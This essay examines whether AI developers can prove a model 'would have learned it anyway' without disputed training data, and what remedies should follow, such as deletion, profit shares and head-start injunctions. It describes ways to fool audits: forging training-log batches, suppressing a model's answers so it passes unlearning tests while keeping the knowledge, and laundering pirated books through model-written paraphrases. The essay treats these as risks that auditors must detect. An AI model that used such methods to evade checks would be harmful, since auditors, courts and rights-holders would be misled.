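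A developer could try to prove its claim with a training log. The developer saves the model's parameters at many points, along with the batch of examples used in each step. A checker loads one saved version, repeats the training step that followed and compares the result with the next saved version. Rounding varies slightly from run to run, so the checker has to accept a small error.

That tolerance makes forgery possible. Each training step depends on the average effect of a batch, and another batch can have nearly the same average. To hide a disputed example, the developer draws many batches from the rest of the data, calculates the step each would cause, and logs the batch whose step is closest to the real one. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the parameters after a forged step were typically a distance of about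 0.000001 from the true ones. Large batches are easier to forge because their averages vary less.

The model hasn't changed, but its log now describes training without the disputed example. A developer could not fairly offer such a log as evidence that the model would have learned the material anyway. The log shows that somebody could have reached the same parameters with hand-picked batches, but the learned-anyway test depends on what ordinary training on the remaining data would have produced. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only how the developer trained the model, not the parameters by themselves.

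Having both the model and the disputed book is not enough either. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) describes a learner that stores only the smallest positive example it has seen. Suppose one dataset contains 3, 4 and 8 and another contains 3, 7 and 8. Both give a model of 3, but retraining without the 3 gives 4 on the first dataset and 7 on the second, because only the first has a close substitute for 3. Someone who has only the model and the deleted example cannot tell which dataset was used. Language models retain much more about their data than this learner does, but whether an example is redundant still depends on the rest of the data, so an auditor needs access to it.

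### How hard a forged log is to make

Later work suggests that a careful checker would catch most forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors in forged steps with the rounding errors in honest ones. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors in the forged steps were at least 10,000 times larger in two common number formats. In bfloat16, a less precise format, they were about 100 times larger.

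Replacing a single example was easier. In a batch of 100 with bfloat16, the errors from forging were sometimes no larger than those from honest training. This is closer to removing one author's book. But the forger has to succeed every time the example appears in training, and the error varied a lot in size between stages.

Honest developers can also fail the check. Suliman and colleagues describe a checker who allows an error of 0.00000001, the usual level on the checker's own graphics processor. An honest log from a different type of processor could be off by a hundred times as much. With the original hardware, software and random seeds, and with automatic speed tuning switched off, they could repeat training exactly, which would let a checker reject any discrepancy. But their largest model had under 6 million parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work for a run spread over thousands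 of processors.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacement examples are. Under certain conditions, the share of possible examples that match a step to within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20 and ε is 0.01, this comes to 10⁻²⁰. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which a statistical test could flag. However, a text collection that contains a near-copy of the disputed page already has a natural-looking replacement. This defence is probably weakest where redundancy is greatest, which is also where developers are most likely to say that the model would have learned it anyway.

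Cryptography may eventually help, because a zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a whole training run this way still takes far too much computation for large language models. In its method, the developer locks in a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations the paper covered took 131 seconds.

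Locking in the model before an audit stops a developer from substituting a different one after seeing the questions, but it does not show what the model trained on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which the developer locks in both the training data and the model, and auditors can later query them. Such proofs of training are still prototypes.

### What an author can prove from outside

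Membership inference tests are meant to show from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data, typically by checking whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that judging what is suspicious requires a comparison with a model trained without the text. The text's author doesn't have such a model, so she cannot say how often the test would flag a text that the developer never used.

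They suggest planting evidence in advance. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that had not trained on the number would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it among the 1,000 most likely of the billion possibilities. Because the number is random, the developer could not argue that the model would have learned it anyway, except from a copy of the article. But the number would prove only that the developer used the article. The model could still have learned the article's facts from other sources.

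Other tests are easier to defeat. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag examples that closely resemble the training data but were not in it. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests became much less reliable when models were fine-tuned on paraphrased texts, although the models kept the content. It also notes that the fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model's behaviour. An author will probably learn more from the developer's records than from testing its model.

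### Even a genuine retrained model leaves room for dispute

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied how well common tests work when a genuine retrained model is available. They taught invented facts to nine small models (up to 1.7 billion parameters), with five random seeds for each. In each of the 45 runs, the model learned four facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept. For comparison, they repeated the training without the four facts to be forgotten.

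They measured results in nats. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, its loss is −ln p nats, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and 0.05 gives about 3. A difference of one nat in loss means one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

Repeating the retraining could change the result for a single fact. In the median of five model families, 90% of these differences were within 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. This limit ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across the families. With only one retrained model, neither the developer nor the author can therefore conclude much from a gap of 0.93 nats.

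One common test checks whether an unlearned model matches the retrained model on the wordings the researchers used in training. When Yang and Yeung tried new wordings, models that had passed this test still gave the supposedly forgotten answers about 17 times the probability expected for facts they had never learned, a difference of 2.82 nats. The developer's reply could have the same weakness. The original and retrained models may agree on questions the developer chose but differ on others, so someone else should write some of the questions.

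Yang and Yeung also tried a certificate with fixed pass marks. To pass, a model had to show no sign of the forgotten facts, have a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the facts it should keep, and return to nearly its original state after relearning the forgotten ones. The retrained model passed in only 1 of the 45 cases, although it had never seen the forgotten facts. The pass marks were unrealistic, since even the original model, which had learned every fact, exceeded the loss limit on the facts to be kept in 41 cases. A tribunal that set a fixed standard without first testing it on genuine retrained models could reject an honest developer's evidence.

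Finally, they lowered the original model's scores for the forgotten answers just before each word was selected, which cut the odds of those answers by a factor of about 22,000. The knowledge was still in the model, but the model passed every question-based test in 12 of the 45 cases. Detecting the trick requires relearning experiments or access to the model's internals.

A developer who wants the counterfactual gap to look small could misuse this method on the original model. Suppose the original answers 90% of questions about a book and the retrained model answers 5%. If the developer suppresses the original's answers until it also scores 5%, the gap disappears. Auditors therefore need the original model as it was before the developer added any filters.

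The study also gives a reason to insist on retraining. A model that has forgotten a fact can still do better on it than on facts it never learned, if the remaining data lets it infer the fact. On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, the official retrained model had losses of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the removed questions, compared with about 8 on new ones. Without a retrained model, a tester might instead require the model to do as badly on removed facts as on facts it never learned. That test rejected every unlearned model Yang and Yeung tried, and it can't be used to check the developer's reply that the model could have learned the answer from other data.

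They did find a useful preliminary check. They put the remaining evidence for a fact into the prompt of a model that had not trained on the facts, and compared its loss with that of the model trained on everything. In a controlled experiment, this estimate correlated at 0.97 with the true gap. A developer could try the same with the documents that supposedly make a book redundant. If the model still can't answer with those documents in its prompt, the claim that it would have learned the information anyway is doubtful. If it can, the documents contain the information, but the model might not have learned it from them in the original training run.

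### Redundancy made on purpose

A developer can also create the other sources itself. Ertan and colleagues keep a document's headings and citations but have another model rewrite the prose. They generate three versions of each passage and pick the one that best keeps the meaning while changing the wording. A developer could rewrite a pirated book this way, delete the original and retrain. The gap would be close to zero, and a filter for matching text might find nothing. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models even learned a text from scrambled versions that contained no long run of its words.

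Such a gap is real for the forget set the developer chose, but that set is wrong because it leaves out the rewritten book, which exists only because the developer had the original. The forget set should also include summaries, practice questions and any other text that a model wrote from the book. A developer may have made these for innocent reasons, such as getting more training text, but they still aren't independent sources. If the developer made them after the author complained, they also aren't evidence of what the original model would have learned.

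Text written by a model can also pass on traits that no reader would notice in it. In a 2025 experiment on what they call subliminal learning, Cloud and co-workers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the same starting model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%.

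The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share a starting point. A retrained model that starts from new random parameters is therefore less likely to pick up traits this way than one that starts from an earlier version of the original. The experiment tested preferences and similar traits, not whether lists of numbers can pass on the plot of a novel. Still, a developer can't show that text written by the original model is clean just by reading or filtering it. The developer needs a record of which model wrote each document and what that model had trained on.

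### A presumption against derived models

In *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal rule, adapted from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine, for chains of models that train on one another's output. They worry that after a few generations an author could no longer trace her work, even if the last model still benefits from it.

The rule applies only after a court has found that a developer trained a first model unlawfully and that fair use does not excuse it. The author must then show that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. This could mean that its developer started from the first model's parameters, distilled or merged them, or relied substantially on text the first model generated. If she succeeds, the court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer must rebut the presumption.

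Under the ordinary federal rule, a presumption shifts only the burden of production, so the developer has to put forward some evidence. Mukherjee and Chang would also shift the burden of persuasion, so the developer would have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence and would lose if the court remained undecided. They argue that this is fair because the developer has the records. American patent law has a similar rule for secret manufacturing processes, under which the accused company may have to prove that it used a different process.

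The developer can rebut the presumption in two ways:

- It can prove a clean lineage, with lists of its training data, licences and a record of which earlier models it built on.
- It can prove a cure, either by retraining from scratch on lawful data or by unlearning whose success independent auditors have verified.

Mukherjee and Chang compare these to the independent-source and attenuation exceptions for unlawfully obtained evidence. The attenuation comparison is loose, because a developer who retrains from scratch creates a new independent source, as in *Murray*, rather than relying on a weak link to the unlawful act.

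Neither rebuttal corresponds to inevitable discovery, the exception from *Nix v. Williams*. A developer who shows that its model would have learned the same things from lawful data has not proved a clean lineage, because it did not train the model that way, and it has not cured anything either. If it has already trained a good model on lawful data alone to prove the point, it can offer that model instead. Under this proposal, the learned-anyway test would mainly affect the remedy. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to choose from a graduated set of remedies: limited injunctions, including head-start injunctions, then royalties or profits, and finally, in exceptional cases, destruction of the model.

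The proposal also leaves out the most common dispute, which is about the first model. No presumption applies when the developer says that this model would have learned a book anyway, although the argument about who has the records is just as strong in that case.

### The case against shifting the burden

Critics could say that developers would avoid useful work because they could not be sure of clearing themselves later. Keeping full records and rebuilding models also takes a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. Mukherjee and Chang answer that their rule applies only after a court ruling, that a developer may be able to fix one component instead of the whole model, and that standard tools will make record-keeping cheaper. They add that the present uncertainty may deter small companies more than a strict but clear rule would.

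A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the argument for shifting the burden assumes the accused developer has the evidence, but many developers of derived models do not. A small company may have fine-tuned an open-weight model without seeing its original training data, and so know no more about that data than the author does. It would make more sense to seek the records from the original model's developer and require the small company to account only for the data it added.

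An honest developer may also be unable to prove its case. Its log may fail the check because the original hardware is gone, or its retrained model may fail a badly chosen standard. If anyone who suspects a developer could force it to retrain, weak claims would cost developers huge sums. Requiring the author first to show some reason to think the developer used her work would reduce that problem.

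The choice matters most when the measurements are noisy. Suppose a tribunal decides to ignore any gap below 0.05, and the measured gap is 0.03 with a standard error of 0.04. If the author has to prove with 95% confidence that there is any gap, she fails. If the developer has to prove with 95% confidence that the gap is below 0.05, it fails too. But if the developer only has to show that the gap is more likely than not below 0.05, it succeeds, because the probability is about 69% (assuming normally distributed errors and no other evidence).

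Once the author has shown that her work was probably in the data, it seems right to make the developer of the original model prove its claim that the model would have learned the material anyway. Only the developer can pay for more training runs, and it would have no reason to do so if the author bore the burden, because it would then benefit from noisy evidence. A preponderance standard would be enough in most cases. For hazardous data, a safety body could reasonably demand more certainty, because a mistake could harm people outside the dispute.

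### Evidence a tribunal could demand

The most useful record is a manifest, which lists every training document with its source and a hash, a short code that changes if the document changes. The developer should lodge the manifest or a hash of it with an outsider before training, so it can't rewrite the list unnoticed after a complaint. A hash doesn't prove that the list is complete, but an auditor could test that by rerunning random stretches of the training log, on the original type of hardware if possible. The auditor should also search the data for near-copies, paraphrases and text that other models wrote from the disputed work.

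The developer would then retrain smaller models of several sizes, with and without the disputed material. Before seeing any results, it should preregister the experiment by filing a plan that sets out the forget set, the measures, the number of seeds and the gap that counts as negligible. Otherwise the developer could try ten versions and report the one with the smallest gap. The auditor should write some of the test questions and keep them secret until the models are finished.

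The tribunal also has to check that the test could have gone against the developer. Yang and Yeung tested whether models retained four facts by ranking each model's results on those facts against its results on facts it had never learned. With only four comparison facts there are 70 possible arrangements, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance 1 time in 70. Because they were testing up to 20 models at once, they needed a probability of 1 in 400 or lower. The test could never have rejected any model, however much it had retained, so a report of "no significant difference" would have been worthless. With 16 comparison facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

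Developers will object that such an audit exposes trade secrets. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the developer first give its records to the other side's outside lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order. If the records don't settle the matter, a neutral expert appointed by the court can test the model privately and report only the conclusions.

Some developers will no longer have the records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to scrutinise how AI companies delete data. An American court can already penalise a party that destroys electronic evidence after it should have foreseen a lawsuit. A tribunal has little reason to give the benefit of the doubt to a developer that deleted its manifest after receiving an author's complaint. A developer that never kept one, because nobody did when it trained the model, can still retrain small models on whatever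 data survives, but the tribunal should give the result less weight.

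## What remedy should follow from the answer?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has used model deletion more than any other authority. Its orders do not allow for the learned-anyway test. A company that used unlawful data to build a model must delete the model, even if it can prove that the model would have been just as good without the data.

### Deletion "in whole or in part"

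Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used a Facebook app to collect profile data on more than 50 million people. The legal scholar Christina Lee writes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) that the app promised not to collect identifying information and then did so. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave the company ten days to delete the data. The company also had to delete any algorithm or other product that "originated, in whole or in part," from that data.

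In 2021 the FTC used similar words against Everalbum, which had developed face recognition from photos that customers stored in its app. Everalbum had to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" those customers' biometric data. By March 2025, Lee had counted at least ten such cases. The order against Ring, which makes home cameras, made an exception for deletion that was technically infeasible, but not for models that the recordings had hardly affected.

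The FTC has sometimes asked for less. In a 2023 case about children's voice recordings, Amazon kept the models it had already trained on them, and the order limited only what it could train afterwards.

Companies accepted nearly all of these orders in settlements, and Cambridge Analytica had shut down before the FTC filed its complaint, so no judge had to decide whether the wording was fair. When Wilf-Townsend surveyed the law in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), no court had yet ruled on model deletion.

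The FTC now seems less keen on the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The FTC's settlement with the dating service OkCupid, announced the same day, doesn't require anyone to delete anything, although OkCupid had given users' photos to an unrelated company in breach of its own privacy policy.

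Clarifai, the company that received the photos, deleted them anyway. In April it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and there was no public finding on how much the photos had contributed to the models.

Regulators in other countries have also used the remedy. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which users would run short of money. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million people who had not properly consented.

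### How much of the model comes from the data?

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful document is enough to condemn a model. He thinks the rule was reasonable in the early cases, where specialised models probably got most of their value from the unlawful data. He worries about what it would do to large general models, and uses Shakespeare as an example. Suppose it turned out that OpenAI had no right to train GPT-4 on the complete works:

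884,647 words × 100 tokens per 75 words ≈ 1.18 million tokens

1.18 million ÷ 13 trillion tokens ≈ 0.000009%

The 13 trillion figure is the reported size of GPT-4's training data. Under the FTC's wording, OpenAI would have to destroy the model, even though the model would probably write code and translate about as well without the plays. The same would be true if the unlawful item were one 500-word blog post.

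Such a rule would also distort lawsuits. Suppose the blog post adds $100 to the value of a model that would cost $100 million to replace. If the post's author has a right to have the model deleted, she could demand almost $100 million not to enforce it. Wilf-Townsend expects private claimants to use this leverage even if public agencies would not.

The calculation is a good argument against automatic deletion, but a text's share of the training data doesn't measure how much worse the model would be without it. Lee gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant built by training GPT-4 further on more than 30,000 legal questions. The questions are a tiny part of the product's training text, but probably account for much of its value to lawyers. Even for Shakespeare, the effect of removing the text depends on which ability is tested. A model trained without any copy of the plays could still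 summarise *Hamlet* from the commentary, but it would be much worse at reciting the fourth act.

Wilf-Townsend wants courts to start with proportion. A judge would estimate roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If the data accounts for most of it, deletion is appropriate. Otherwise deletion is probably too harsh, but two considerations could still justify it:

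- culpability, for instance if the developer knew it was breaking the law or had done so repeatedly;
- hardship, meaning the harm to the claimant if the model survives, compared with the harm to the developer and the public if it doesn't.

The judge would also consider whether a milder order, such as one requiring output filters, would be enough.

He compares this with cases about buildings that cross a property line. If a landowner builds slightly over the boundary by honest mistake, and removing the wall would be very expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land. They are much less forgiving if the builder knew where the boundary was. A developer resembles the honest builder if it bought a dataset with no reason to suspect that a few documents were unlawful, but not if it knowingly downloaded pirated books.

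The learned-anyway test could supply the estimate of how much the data contributed, though a court often won't need an experiment. Wilf-Townsend says it is fairly easy to see that one John Irving novel does not account for much of GPT-4's value. The question is harder when a developer has fine-tuned a general model on unlawful specialist data. But these cases may also be the cheapest to test, because the developer often still has the general model and can fine-tune it again without the disputed data.

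### Which alternatives should count?

Lee divides model deletion into two remedies. Data-based deletion applies to a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, whatever the model does, while use-based deletion applies to a model whose use causes harm, even if all its training data was lawful. An author objecting to tainted data would ask for data-based deletion, and a safety body objecting to hazardous data is closer to asking for use-based deletion.

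Confusing the two can produce an order that fails to address the problem. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In one case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to an image labelled "a white lady with blonde hair". The FTC objected to how Rite Aid used the system, but its 2024 order required the company to delete models built from the photos it had collected. Lee points out that this had little effect on Rite Aid, which did not develop such models, and would not have stopped staff from overreacting to a false match. The harm to these shoppers did not depend on how much their photos could have improved a later model.

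For data-based deletion, Lee asks what would have existed without the wrong. The FTC's rule assumes there would have been no model. That may be right if a product gets most of its value from unlawful data, as CoCounsel would if its makers had stolen the legal questions. But OpenAI would still have trained GPT-4 without Shakespeare, so Lee thinks the proper comparison there is with a model trained on everything else, which is the same as the retrained model.

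She does not accept every alternative that a wrongdoer might propose. Suppose an employee embezzles $100,000 and buys a property that is now worth $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, and the employee can't keep the extra $50,000 by showing that he could have bought it with his own savings. A developer who says it could have paid for a licence is making the same argument. It has a better argument if it says the model would have learned the same thing from the rest of the data, because it is then denying that the book produced any gain.

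Deletion can also punish the wrong party. A data supplier might break the law and assure a developer that the data is legal to use. If a court then orders the developer to delete its model, the developer and every business that relies on the model suffer, but the supplier may lose nothing.

### Can anything done later cure the copying?

In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, a position paper for ICML, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer cannot remove its liability for unlawful copying by changing the trained model. They give four arguments that the developer is still liable even if unlearning works perfectly, meaning that the altered model gives every possible output with the same probability as a model retrained without the data.

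The first is that the wrong is complete when the developer saves a pirated book, and the developer copies the book again when it loads it into memory for training. Removing the book later may reduce the penalty, as returning a stolen bicycle may reduce a thief's sentence, but it doesn't undo the wrong.

The second argument is that the model's weights may themselves be a copy. American law defines a copy as something that holds a work in a stable form and lets people perceive it, if necessary with a machine. The weights are stored as permanent files, and an attacker may be able to extract text from them even if a filter keeps ordinary users from seeing it.

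The third argument doesn't depend on copyright. In a 1996 case, an American court enforced a licence against someone who had copied telephone listings for resale, even though copyright did not protect them. A developer that trains a commercial model on data licensed only for research also breaks its agreement, whatever the model learns.

The last argument is that deleting the files would still leave the developer with what it gained by taking the data. It avoided paying for a licence and reached the market sooner. If deletion is the worst penalty, the developer has little reason to obey the law next time.

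The paper also answers three objections:

- Some people compare training with Google's scanning of books for a search engine, which a court allowed. The paper replies that the search engine sent readers to the books, whereas a language model competes with them.
- Others cite a ruling that let a company copy game software in order to make compatible games. The paper replies that those games did not replace the software the company had copied.
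- A third objection is that nobody can negotiate with millions of authors. The paper says that organisations could sell licences on behalf of many authors at once.

The argument about completed acts is correct, since a gap of zero can't show that the developer never copied the book. But the paper also starts from the premise that training on copyrighted work without permission is infringement, and American courts have not generally agreed. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that the training was fair use, though he did not excuse Anthropic for building a permanent library of pirated books.

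The argument about weights is strong against a filter, and against unlearning that changes a model's answers but leaves traces in its parameters, as with the model that imitated an English-only model and then quickly relearned Korean. It is much weaker against full retraining, because the forget set plays no part in making the new weights. The paper advises developers to return to a version saved before the disputed data was used and retrain from there on lawful data. This advice seems to imply that retraining can produce a clean model for the future, even though it can't undo the earlier copying.

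The learned-anyway test also has a role in the argument about gains. The paper relies on *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), which concerned a film that copied a play. The Supreme Court let the playwrights recover only a fifth of the film's profits, because most of the rest came from the actors and other contributions. A small gap would reduce a claim to a model's profits in the same way. It would not give the author the licence fee the developer avoided paying.

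Judge Alsup also considered the books that Anthropic pirated and later bought in print. He wrote that a later purchase "will not absolve it of liability for the theft" but might affect the damages.

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not any model. The payment per book was the same regardless of how much difference the book made to any model, which makes sense as payment for copying but not as a share of the model's value.

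### Do the weights contain a copy?

American copyright law lets a court order the destruction of equipment used to make unlawful copies. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Wilf-Townsend thinks the statute could plausibly cover a model that reproduces protected text. Because the statute doesn't require destruction, judges would still weigh whether money is an adequate remedy and how an order would affect both sides and the public.

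Two European courts reached different conclusions about model weights in November 2025. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a regional court in Munich decided a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of the lyrics of nine German songs, because the models had memorized the lyrics and users could get them out with simple prompts.

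The rulings concern different laws and different kinds of model, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if other courts follow the Munich ruling, the learned-anyway test will be a weak defence against a claim that a model contains a copy. For example, song lyrics appear on many websites, so a developer might show that a model trained without one of those sites would have memorized the same lyrics from the others. But that model would also contain a copy, and the songwriter could object to it for the same reason.

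### Why a privacy right can survive a gap of zero

Lee reports that Opinion 28/2024 from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, allows them to consider "ordering the erasure" of an unlawfully trained model. The opinion treats erasure as a last resort. Regulators should first consider milder measures, such as a fine or deleting part of the dataset, and any measure must be proportionate.

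The opinion also says that a developer who processed personal data unlawfully to train a model may still use the model lawfully if it is anonymous and using it involves no other personal data. A model is anonymous if the chance of anyone obtaining personal data from it is insignificant. The regulator therefore has to examine what people can obtain from the model, not what it would have learned from other data.

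Suppose a developer unlawfully trains a model on a million people's medical records, including one woman's. Removing her record would not change how well the model diagnoses illness, so her record adds close to nothing to the developer's profits. A remedy based on profits would therefore give her almost nothing. But she may still be entitled to have her data erased, because that right does not depend on whether the data was valuable to the developer.

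The harm to her can also be much larger than the developer's gain. Wilf-Townsend notes that a person's location may be worth very little to an advertiser but a great deal to a stalker. The gap in diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure the harm to her, so the developer should also test whether the model reveals her illness when trained with her record and when trained without it.

Even a gap of zero on that question may not end her complaint. If the model would still reveal her illness because it also trained on a leaked hospital spreadsheet, the developer has found a second source that it must justify or remove. If the information came from an interview she gave to a newspaper, the developer may have a better legal basis for using it. The regulator can use the test result to decide where to look next, but not to settle whether she has a right to erasure.

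### Matching the remedy to the answer

No court or regulator appears to have adopted the learned-anyway test as a rule for choosing remedies, though Wilf-Townsend and Lee have proposed rules that come close. The table lists remedies that may fit each answer.

| Result of the comparison | Tainted data | Hazardous data |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap for the disputed data alone | A share of profits, retraining or deletion | Retrain without the data |
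| Large gap only for a group of sources | One remedy for the whole group | Retrain without the whole group |
| Small gap even for the group | Payment for the copying, and output limits if needed | Control use or access, or do nothing |
| The model would have learned it later | Payment for the lead, or a head-start injunction | Delay release while people prepare defences |

If the gap is large, the data gave the developer value it would not otherwise have had. Suppose an AI legal assistant earns $50 million, and without stolen training questions it would have earned $5 million. The owner of the questions has a good claim to much of the other $45 million. Deletion is also proportionate, because most of the product's value came from the stolen questions. In a private lawsuit, the owner may not want the product deleted. Wilf-Townsend expects the two sides to bargain, with the developer paying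 the owner not to enforce the deletion order. A public agency can't easily sell its consent this way, so it should be more careful about destroying something useful.

Now suppose the assistant would have earned $49.9 million without the questions. Using them added only $100,000, so deletion would be out of proportion. A licence might have cost $400,000, though, and the developer saved that money even if the questions were nearly useless to it. The developer could reasonably reply that nobody would pay $400,000 to earn $100,000, but when it took the questions, it may not have known how little they would add. If other developers paid the same owner for a licence, their price seems a fairer starting point than a calculation made afterwards.

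If the gap is small, retraining does little for the claimant, but the developer also loses little in quality, so the main objection is cost. If the developer has already trained a full-sized replacement to prove its point, it has already spent most of that money, and a court could reasonably tell it to sell the replacement instead of the original. If it used only small models as evidence, retraining the full-sized one could still be very expensive and bring almost no benefit.

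Output limits are useful when an author's book makes a large difference only to whether the model can recite it. An order to block long passages of the book from the model's output addresses the recitation without changing the rest of the model. Such an order is also worth considering when removing one copy of the book would make no difference to recitation because unlicensed copies remain in the data.

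If documents make a difference only as a group, separate lawsuits will produce the wrong result. In the example of 40 pirated documents from 40 owners, each owner could show almost no difference. A court could instead hear the claims together, set one payment for the group and divide it, perhaps using Shapley values. Wilf-Townsend similarly recommends collective lawsuits because many small harms may together justify a stronger order.

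### An 18-month head start

Suppose a developer trains a model on a rival's confidential manuals for designing industrial pumps and starts selling the model. Twelve months later, an engineering society publishes equivalent methods it worked out independently. A developer using only lawful data would need another six months to collect the new material, train a model and test it. An experiment confirms that a model trained on the society's publication instead of the manuals designs pumps equally well. The manuals therefore gave the first developer an 18-month lead.

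One approach is to ban pump design with the model until month 18 and make the developer pay for sales before the ban. If the ability brings in $2 million of extra profit each month, the result depends on when the court rules:

| Month of the ruling | Remaining ban | Months of early sales | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months | 6 | $12 million |
| 15 | 3 months | 15 | $30 million |
| 24 | None | 18 | $36 million |

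The ban and the period of early sales always add up to 18 months. A developer that delays the case avoids more of the ban but has to pay more.

The other approach is to ban pump design for 18 months from the date of the ruling, with no payment. If the court rules in month 6, the ban ends in month 24. By then the developer has had six months of sales, the same as if it had entered the market lawfully in month 18. This approach is simpler, but it keeps a useful product from customers even after lawful competitors could be selling one. It may also be too lenient, because the months before rivals arrive are usually the most profitable. Imposing both the payment and the full 18-month ban would penalize the developer twice for the same lead.

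If the developer can reliably block pump design, the ban should cover only that. Otherwise the court has to choose between stopping the whole model, including everything it learned lawfully, and ordering payment alone.

Month 12 is the right date only if the society's engineers learned the methods independently of the developer's model. If they had learned them by using the model, the publication would result from the wrong, and the developer would have to show when the methods would have become public if nobody had misused the manuals.

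Head-start injunctions come from trade secret law, and it isn't clear that a court would grant one in an ordinary copyright case. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to AI models, because deleting the source files does not take away the time a developer gained. If a court refused the injunction, it could still use the 18 months to calculate a payment.

### Remedies for hazardous data

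A safety body usually has no lost licence fee to recover and may not object to how the developer got the data. It wants to make the model less dangerous, so use-based remedies suit it better. Lee compares these remedies with product recalls. A recall can mean adding a warning, repairing a part or taking a product off the market, and regulators are supposed to use the strongest measure only if nothing milder works.

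Regulators can also recall a product without knowing what caused the defect. They began recalling cars with Takata airbags, which could burst and injure people, before they knew why the airbags were failing. Similarly, a regulator could act against a model that helps people make weapons without knowing which documents it learned this from. If a developer shows that the listed papers made no difference, removing them won't work, but the model may still be unsafe.

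If the gap for the listed papers is large, retraining without them addresses the source of the problem. If it is small, the regulator needs a wider measure, which could be requiring the developer to remove the whole subject from the training data, make the model refuse certain requests, or limit the ability to users it has checked. If none of these would reduce the danger enough to justify the loss of useful knowledge, it may be right to leave the data alone. Lee points out that a pen dropped from a tall building could injure someone, but nobody would ban pens for that reason.

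Regulators have little experience with such orders. The EU's AI Act allows AI systems to be withdrawn and recalled, which some commentators read as a power to have models destroyed. The FTC, by contrast, set aside an order in December 2025 that had barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC had imposed the order partly because users could produce false reviews, but it reconsidered whether possible misuse by customers justified such a restriction, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

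The timing of a measure matters most for models with public weights. A court can order the developer to delete its own copy, but as Wilf-Townsend notes, the order generally won't bind the people who have already downloaded the model. A regulator that wants to keep users from getting a dangerous ability has to act before the developer publishes the weights.
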